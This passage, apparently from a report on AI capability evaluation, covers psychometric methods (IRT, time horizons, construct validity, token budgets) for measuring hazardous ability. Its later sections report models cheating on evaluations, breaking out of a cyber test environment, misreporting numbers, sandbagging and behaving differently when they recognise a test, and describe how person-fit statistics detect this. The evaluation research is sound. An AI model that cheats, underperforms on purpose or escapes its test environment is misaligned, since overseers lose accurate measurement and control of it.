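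Task difficulty could also be measured in money. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about $2,500, with a lot of uncertainty, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. A cost scale can count partial improvements, but it requires tasks for which researchers can reconstruct what people spent, and attackers don't usually publish their spending.

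### Rating what a task demands

Human time combines everything that makes a task slow into one number. Zhou and colleagues separate the sources of difficulty by rating each task on 18 scales before any model attempts it. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the task is to have appeared in public sources, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs and so is close to METR's measure of difficulty.

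Keeping volume, the amount of work in a task, separate from skill matters because a designer can make a test harder by putting ten simple sums in one question and requiring all ten answers to be right. The question takes longer and offers more chances for error, but it requires no more skill with numbers than a single sum. METR deals with the same problem by excluding long tasks that could be split into independent pieces.

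Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and three example questions for each level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its average agreement with the consensus of five people was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the questions were text-based and tested general ability or knowledge, and none tested a hazardous skill.

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand exceeds the one they are measuring. They plot the model's success rate against the rated level of that demand, fit a logistic curve and find the level at which it crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with 62% accuracy on the questions used for that estimate. Copying the hardest questions 500 times would reduce its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at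 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on the other models in the study.

The ratings can help explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The task exceeds the model's ability only on the second scale, so if the model fails, that shortfall is the likely cause. A security analyst could use the same comparison to see what a model would need to get past a bottleneck, and whether a human accomplice could supply it.

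Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the question ratings, including an extra rating for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured each predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

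| Questions predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks withheld from training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks withheld from training | 0.75 |

This is the best evidence that demands rated in advance track difficulty for language models. A predictor fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks, so the ratings seem to capture something more general than wording. The drop to 0.75 is still a concern, especially since the reasoning models, which are most like the models evaluators now worry about, lost more than the others.

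The battery also has a ceiling. Even on questions rated 5, the best models' success rates were well above 0%. To make every curve eventually come down, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20 with no successes and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on this artificial point, for the same reason that a horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on METR's old suite.

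*Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, and other researchers have reused the method. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller test sets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics from −3 to +3 for their four harmless propensities and had GPT-4.1 rate the range of each propensity within which a model would succeed. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The original rubrics have no scale for exploit development, and they group knowledge of computer science with mathematics and statistics under formal sciences. Evaluators would have to write new scales for cyber tasks, then check that the ratings predict success.

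### Predicting difficulty from a task's features

The *linear logistic test model*, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, keeps the one-parameter formula but calculates each task's difficulty from its features:

b = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The f terms are features that the designer records in advance, the w terms are the amounts of difficulty they add, and c is a constant. As an invented example, suppose analysts find from safe challenges that difficulty starts at −2 and rises by 0.8 for each step in an exploit, plus 1.5 if the vulnerability is unpublished. A three-step exploit of a known vulnerability has a difficulty of 0.4, and a model with an ability of 2 should succeed 83% of the time. A six-step exploit of an unpublished vulnerability has a difficulty of 4.3, so analysts can predict, without running the task, that the same model would succeed about 9% of the time.

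Voudouris and colleagues argue that IRT can't go beyond tasks people have tested, but they name this method as an exception. The method still depends partly on scores, because analysts estimate the weights from models' results. A new training method might make long chains easier and so reduce the weight for each step. The method also assumes that the features' effects on difficulty add up. If instead every step were 0.3 units harder when the vulnerability was unpublished, the six-step exploit would have a difficulty of 6.1 and the model's chance of success would be under 2%.

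### Extrapolating to tasks that nobody can run

All these methods are attractive mainly because they could let evaluators extrapolate from safe tasks to dangerous ones, which Voudouris and colleagues propose but don't test. Human times and demand ratings at least make this extrapolation possible, since an expert can rate a dangerous task, or estimate how long it would take, without anyone attempting it.

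The calculation is fragile even when the safe and dangerous tasks differ only in length. Two curves can both have a 50% horizon of two hours, one with β = 0.45 and the other with β = 0.75. On four-hour tasks, they predict success rates of 39% and 32%, a gap that would take a couple of hundred tasks to detect reliably. On a 32-hour task, they predict 14% and 5%. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that task would have a 78% chance of at least one success on the first curve and a 38% chance on the second. Results on very short tasks would help show which β is right, but only if the curve keeps the same shape from short tasks to long ones.

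A change in the kind of task is a bigger problem. A dangerous task may involve a demand that none of the safe ones do, such as staying hidden from an active defender, and the fitted curve has no term for it. The closest test of this is the predictions on withheld benchmarks. They show only that rated demands can be used to rank questions on unfamiliar safe tests by how likely a model is to solve them, with a noticeable loss of accuracy. Those benchmarks weren't systematically harder than the ones used for training. The predictor was also a random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar past questions, so it can't project a further fall in success beyond the hardest questions in its training data.

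Evaluators could run a stricter test using only safe cyber tasks. They would fit a curve to the easier half of the tasks and publish predictions for the harder half before running it. If the predictions failed, nobody should trust the same curve to predict performance on an attack against a power grid. If they succeeded, evaluators would have grounds for extrapolating to longer or more complicated versions of the same work, but a security expert would still need to judge whether the real attack is a version of that work.

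## Separating hazardous ability from general ability

A new model may beat its predecessor on a test of exploit development because it improved specifically at writing exploits, or because it improved at nearly everything, including mathematics and summarizing contracts. The score is the same either way, so psychometricians look at how the test correlates with other tests. *Convergent evidence* shows that tests of the same construct agree with each other, and *discriminant evidence* shows that they agree less with tests of different constructs.

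### Crossing constructs with formats

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod design* to detect this. Researchers measure several constructs, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. For example, evaluators could test the same group of models on cyber skill and biology skill, using both a multiple-choice quiz and practical tasks for each. The table gives three invented sets of correlations.

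| Pair of tests | In common | If the skills are separate | If general ability dominates | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber quiz, cyber tasks | Construct | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Biology quiz, biology tasks | Construct | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Cyber quiz, biology quiz | Format | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Cyber tasks, biology tasks | Format | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Cyber quiz, biology tasks | Neither | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
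| Biology quiz, cyber tasks | Neither | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

If the skills are separate, scores on the two cyber tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on either biology test, even though the cyber tests differ in format. If general ability dominates, the cyber scores correlate even more strongly, but so does every other pair. An evaluator who checked only whether the cyber scores correlate would wrongly conclude that the tests measure a separate cyber skill. If format dominates, a model's quiz score mostly reflects its skill at answering quizzes.

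### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization, and the other 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They could not use the full design because the benchmarks were not built to cross concepts with formats. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, ranked the models on each benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of benchmarks.

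They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, rankings seemed to depend on whether a model's answer fitted the expected format. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

The capability benchmarks resembled the general-ability column of the table. With summarization excluded, two benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, correlated no more strongly on average than two for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Safety benchmarks for the same concept had an average correlation 0.29 lower than capability benchmarks did, and many pairs for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof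 that the benchmarks are badly constructed, because a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't correlate.

A second analysis used answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted the one-parameter IRT formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well each version predicted withheld answers. Using separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge raised the AUROC by only 0.011. The average gain was 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks on the same capability and 0.032 for pairs on the same safety concept.

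The largest gain, 0.062, was between refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at avoiding over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The gain may exaggerate how separate the two abilities are. A formula with one shared ability can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so it would fit badly even if both benchmarks measured the same strictness, with one rewarding it and the other penalizing it.

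Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format seemed to raise the correlation between two benchmarks more than sharing a concept did. When the team sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the estimated coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

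The second comparison is weaker than it looks. A language model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so the effect of the grading method is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The bias benchmarks give better evidence because several of them cover both race and gender. The correlation between race and gender scores on the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender scores on two different benchmarks.

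Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. In BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, a model reads about an ambiguous situation and gets a question that the text doesn't answer. The model may pick a stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

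The researchers had to assign concepts themselves because benchmark papers often describe their aims vaguely. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences and found enough problems to warrant a checklist for establishing construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. It also criticizes researchers for treating measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes. Existing benchmarks therefore lend little credibility to a new hazard test (a test of dangerous knowledge or skill).

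### What refusal benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying variables that could produce the correlations among many tests. They estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of their eight safety benchmarks. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance, two for 69% and three for 77%. They preferred three factors, although one of their statistical checks supported only two.

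The first factor, *refusal strictness*, has HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests that correlate at 0.89, at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal, is at the other end, which supports the idea that refusal and over-refusal are largely one trait. The second factor, *truthfulness*, is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, *contextual harm*, links AdvBench with a benchmark of health questions and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

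The factors also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models graded all four benchmarks on the refusal factor. Both contextual-harm benchmarks used string matching, in which a program searches the answer for set phrases, and the two truthfulness benchmarks used other automatic scorers. The "contextual harm" factor might therefore partly reflect string matching. Rescoring all eight benchmarks by one method would help show whether it does. Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a second grader and got nearly the same results, but both graders were language models.

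All eight benchmarks measure refusal or truthfulness, not hazardous ability. A model can refuse to explain how to make a toxin whether or not it knows how, so its score doesn't show whether it has hazardous knowledge.

Even refusal may not be a single attribute. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. They started from Borsboom's requirement that an attribute exist before a test can measure it. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but three had average pass rates of 92–94%, with too little variation to analyse. That left HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 items.

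The researchers first tested whether one underlying dimension could predict withheld responses as well as several could. The best one-dimensional formula gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%. A formula with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. The copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorized it. When the researchers removed them, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point. Direct and embedded requests may therefore be close enough to measuring one attribute for many practical purposes.

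The researchers' second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores. If the items measured a single attribute, the developer shouldn't have affected the results on any item, but the two groups differed on 13. When the researchers matched models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one of those differences remained. This suggests that most of the differences arose from combining different kinds of request into one score. But the matching used the same items as the comparison, so it could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

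HarmBench contains 56 items on chemical and biological harm and 67 on cybercrime. A model passes each of these items by refusing, so they don't test whether it has hazardous abilities.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

One of Desai and colleagues' 56 benchmarks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers grouped it under "unsafe behavior" with two other benchmarks, one of which measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The group therefore combines a test of what a model knows with tests of how it tends to behave.

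As a group, the three benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. More capable models tended to get worse scores, meaning they showed more hazardous knowledge or more unsafe behaviour. After the researchers reversed the scoring, using separate abilities for an "unsafe behavior" benchmark and a capability benchmark raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.016, not much more than the gain for two capability benchmarks. That average covers three quite different tests, so it is only weak evidence about WMDP alone.

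*Safetywashing* (2024) examined WMDP more directly. Safetywashing means presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety, which is possible when a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. The paper scored WMDP in reverse, so that models with less hazardous knowledge scored higher, and found a strong negative correlation between these scores and general capability. More capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge, so a developer couldn't improve its score just by building a more capable model. The paper concluded that benchmarks of this kind are not prone to safetywashing.

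That finding concerns 2024 models' answers to written questions. Newer models refuse more selectively, which can distort their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues asked it, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. It could therefore have scored at most 33.4%, and if it had answered half of the remaining questions correctly, it would have scored 16.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Such refusals lower a model's WMDP score even if it knows the answers, which weakens the correlation between WMDP scores and general ability.

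Scores on practical cyber tests may track general ability less closely than quiz scores do. GLM-5.2 stands higher on CAISI's cyber scale than on its overall scale, which is a small piece of evidence that the two scales measure different abilities. However, this is only one model, and such estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

### Scale, general ability and specific skills

Factor analyses of general benchmarks repeatedly show one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used a snapshot of frontier models, the first component explained 79.4%.

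The rest of the variance can still form a pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a 2025 analysis by Burnham in which the second component combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham called this profile "Claudiness" because it is common among Claude models. Exploit development relies heavily on coding and hardly at all on vision, so a general score could understate how much such a model would help an attacker.

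The size of a general factor also depends on which models the researchers include. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Across such a range, almost any two difficult tests will correlate, because the smallest models fail both. Suppose a hazard test and a general test correlate at 0.90 across a broad pool. If an evaluator then includes only leading models, whose general ability varies a third as much, the correlation drops to about 0.57, assuming the relation between the tests is otherwise the same. The frontier snapshot in *One Capability or Many?* shows that there can still be a dominant factor in a narrower set of models, but specific skills may still explain much of the gap between two leading models.

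Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a proxy for model size. Factor analysis comes from research on people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the standard method doesn't account for model size. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size but, unlike factor analysis, don't account for measurement error.

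Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two. Size helps to predict a model's underlying capabilities, and the capabilities then predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for error. In a simplified version with a single skill,

ability = c + k × log(size) + u

where c and k are constants that the analyst estimates, and u is the amount by which the model is better or worse than its size predicts. Kearns fitted the full version to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after a penalty for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

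For a hazard test, u could show which models are unusually good at exploit development for their size. But developers often don't publish the sizes of closed models, and a small recent model can outperform a larger old one because it was trained better. In that case, u would include general improvements as well as specific skill. Also, u doesn't measure danger, because an attacker benefits from all of a model's ability, including the part that comes from its size.

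Another approach is to measure general ability directly and remove its effect. *AGC-Bench* (2026) does this for creativity. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models in six creative domains. After the researchers removed the part predictable from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a single factor still accounted for 76.8%. They concluded that their creativity factor was more than fluid reasoning.

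A claim that models have a separate "hazard factor" would need to pass the same check, and evaluators would need to interpret a pass carefully. Suppose that two hazard tests each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and otherwise have nothing in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.81. Controlling for a perfect measure of general ability would reduce that correlation to zero, but controlling for a reasoning test that correlates with general ability at 0.8 would reduce it only to about 0.61. The evaluator would seem to have found a hazardous ability that doesn't exist. Using many general tests instead of one would reduce this error. Desai and colleagues suggest one way to do this, which is to remove the first component of the whole set of correlations.

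### Whether a hazard test adds anything

A strong general factor could make hazard tests largely redundant. If general benchmarks already predict the hazard score, an evaluator learns little from the hazard test and might do better to spend the money on simulations or uplift studies. But the same correlation could mean that danger rises with general ability. Evaluators would then still need to measure hazardous ability directly, because general ability predicts it only approximately.

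How much information the hazard test adds depends on how close a model is to the threshold for requiring safeguards. Suppose that general ability and hazard scores each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, and that a developer must add safeguards once the hazard score is one standard deviation above average. The table shows what an evaluator could infer from general ability alone.

| General ability, in standard deviations above average | Expected hazard score | Chance that the hazard score is above the threshold |
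|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 97% |

The hazard test would rarely change the decision for the first and last models, but for the middle one, an evaluator who relied on general ability would be close to guessing. She also needs hazard results from earlier models to know that the correlation is 0.9, and it could no longer hold if a developer trained a model specially on biology or removed biology from its training data.

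Hazard tests can therefore be useful for decisions without much discriminant evidence, as long as evaluators are careful about what they claim. If a test's score rises with dangerous knowledge, evaluators can use it to identify models that know enough to need a closer look. To claim that a model is unusually dangerous for its general ability, they also need evidence that the test measures something separate from that ability, which the studies of general benchmarks and refusal don't provide.

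Some developers use hazard benchmarks only as preliminary tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework that uses WMDP's biology questions this way. The in-depth evaluation compares the model with experts on questions about biological weapons and has people do safe laboratory experiments with and without a model's help. For cyber, the preliminary tests are public benchmarks such as Cybench, and the in-depth evaluation is an attempt to exploit secured targets in a safe environment. If a preliminary test partly measures general ability, the worst result is an unnecessary in-depth evaluation. A false negative is more serious, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals show that a knowledgeable model could easily produce one.

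The strongest case for a separate hazard test comes from attempts to remove hazardous knowledge by *unlearning*, which is further training intended to make a model lose particular information. If a model's WMDP score falls while its scores in ordinary biology and chemistry hold steady, the hazard test has detected a change that a general benchmark would have missed. This is better discriminant evidence than a correlation across many models, because the developer has deliberately changed one model, whereas separate models can differ in many other ways. The evaluator would still need to check whether the model had lost the knowledge or had only learned to withhold it.

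## Elicitation, cheating and deliberate underperformance

Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what people can do when they try their hardest, from *typical performance*, what they usually do. An exam is meant to measure the first and a personality questionnaire the second. An exam can measure maximum performance only if test-takers try to do well and have enough time and the right equipment. An AI model doesn't meet these conditions if it has learned to withhold its knowledge of biology or if it runs out of computing budget halfway through a task.

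A security analyst needs to know the maximum performance that the actors in her threat model could get from an AI model, because attackers will look for the prompts and tools that work best. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators therefore have to be better than attackers at getting results from the model. That becomes much harder once the weights are public, because attackers can then do almost everything evaluators can. Even if evaluators manage it, an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no person had brought out.

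### What changes a score

The software around a model, known as a *harness*, gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new harness from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Harnesses still affect much newer models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 does better on simulated networks when the harness condenses earlier work, so that the model keeps the relevant information during longer runs.

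Refusals lower a model's score even when it is able to answer, as with the biology and chemistry questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many results were affected by refusals. It gave METR access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task, which may bring out ability that prompts don't. But this requires examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning can't systematically bring out a skill that no human has, such as finding a type of vulnerability that nobody has described.

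The computing budget has become one of the biggest influences on cyber scores. Evaluators usually set it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that averaged ten steps along an attack path with the smaller budget would average about 16 with the larger one.

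UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar pattern on shorter cyber tasks. Agents solved about 8% of these tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the larger budget lengthened the horizon as much as about 13 months of progress would.

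A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would take five to ten times as many tokens. This is a rough guide, because tasks vary a lot around the trend. UK AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and billions for a week's, implies a much steeper rise. Either way, if an analyst fits IRT to runs with a budget cap, the estimated difficulty of the longest tasks will partly reflect the cap.

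The token cap also distorts comparisons between generations, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, UK AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An increase that large would shorten a doubling time from 4.8 months to 3.

Evaluators can use the same number of tokens on one long run or on several short ones. No model that UK AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten separate runs of 10 million tokens would therefore probably all have failed, even though together they use as many tokens as one run of 100 million. Separate attempts are more useful when a task is short and success depends on luck. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success, which for independent attempts is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. If a run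 costs $100 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $5,000 on average, which many criminal groups could afford.

More inference compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The cyber results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) all come from runs in which the agent received feedback from the scorer. Such feedback is harder to get in laboratory work, so the gains on cyber tasks may be a poor guide to gains in biology.

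### Lower bounds and comparisons

When performance is still rising at the end of the token budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. But a plateau shows only that more tokens don't help with that harness. A different harness might still improve performance, as Project Naptime's did.

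Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. Evaluators can still make the more limited claim that a skilled team with a stated budget and tools failed to get the model to do the task. This is useful if the attackers in the threat model have less skill and money than that team, although their tools may improve after the test.

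Eliciting each model's best performance can conflict with comparing models fairly. OpenAI recommends comparing models using the same tasks, scoring and budget, with a harness or set of harnesses chosen in advance. In May 2026 UK AISI explained that it used a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber trend, even though both understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons. The capped figures are useful for tracking progress, but a regulator who compared them with a capability threshold would underestimate what the models can do.

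### When a model cheats

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

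METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is right if the model couldn't have solved any of those four tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is right if it could have solved them all. Leaving them out gives 50%, which assumes the model would have done as well on those four tasks as on the other six. That estimate is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

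METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this strong. The upper bound of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower bound. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusted its tasks. Even under the usual rule, the result depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR instead judged the model's abilities from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

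The effect of cheating on the estimates had grown quickly. According to OpenAI, discounting the successes that came from cheating lowered the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6. Counting those successes roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4, but multiplied it by at least 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A run that METR marks as a failure because the model cheated may still be evidence of a dangerous capability. Finding a flaw in test software takes some of the same skills as finding one in a company's software, and attackers don't have to follow an evaluation's rules. When OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation in July 2026 to get information that helped them cheat, they demonstrated an ability to break into real systems, whether or not their scores were valid. Evaluators could record separately whether a model solved the intended task and what else it exploited.

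Small changes in wording may affect how often a model cheats. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which models tend to take a forbidden shortcut. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With this line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Cheating was also hard to detect. peralice at first thought some of the graders' accusations against Fable 5.2 were errors, and only later found that the model had misreported numbers in its code.

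### Finding underperformance in a response pattern

Sandbagging has the opposite effect on an ability test, because it hides skill the model has. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarizes Anthropic's account of how this might happen. A person could instruct a model to do badly on dangerous capability tests, or the model could do so on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

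*Person-fit statistics* look for signs of this in the pattern of successes and failures. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, its total may look normal although the pattern is very unlikely at its estimated ability. In tests of people, such patterns can indicate cheating or carelessness. A common statistic is

l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD[ℓ]

where ℓ is the logarithm of the pattern's probability at the estimated ability. E[ℓ] and SD[ℓ] are the mean and standard deviation of ℓ that the IRT formula predicts for a model of that ability. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

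Suppose two models attempt four tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Model A solves the two easiest and Model B solves the two hardest. Under the one-parameter formula, both have an estimated ability of 0 because both solved two tasks. At that ability, A's pattern has a probability of 41% and an l_z of 0.9, while B's has a probability of 0.1% and an l_z of −4.5.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this method on 196 HarmBench items. They told models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. In some runs the instruction covered every item. In others it covered only the category of harm in which the model was weakest, or only items with a trigger phrase, both of which they called selective sandbagging. They flagged a run if its l_z was in the range of the lowest 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction.

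| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged, across three prompt wordings | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| One category of harm | 80–100% | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 90–100% | 97% |
| Every item | 18–70% | 35% |

Person-fit missed most runs in which the instruction covered every item, because the model's whole profile shifted and looked like that of an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model with its own past results flagged 84% of those runs. With both checks, the researchers caught 94–97% of runs in every condition. But the second check requires a trustworthy earlier result, which evaluators won't have for a new model.

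The rates are also imprecise, because each combination of wording and condition had only 10 or 11 runs. The 80% figure comes from eight runs out of ten and has a 95% interval of about 44% to 97%. A flag is also weak evidence when sandbagging is rare. If 5 models in 100 sandbag selectively, and person-fit flags 90% of them and 10% of the honest models, it flags 4.5 sandbagging models and 9.5 honest ones on average, so about two-thirds of the flags are false. That is acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look.

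The experiment tested willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than hazardous ability. HarmBench rewards refusal, so the instruction to be cautious raised the models' scores. The models were hiding how readily they would comply, and none was told to fail a task it could do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well person-fit would detect a model that deliberately gave wrong answers about virology or abandoned an exploit. On an ability test, an odd pattern of answers could also have an innocent cause. For example, a model whose developer had removed some biology from its training data might fail easy biology questions and pass hard chemistry ones.

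The models in the experiment were also following simple prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to underperform might be harder to catch, and that they haven't shown their methods would detect a model trained to evade them. A normal person-fit result therefore gives little reassurance about a model that may be underperforming strategically.

### Whether models recognize tests

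A model can also score differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures for one test, which checks whether agents respect warnings they come across. The real-use cases for comparison came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

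All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. But this awareness doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself, because performance didn't change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were in a test. Telling the models what the test measured raised performance if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

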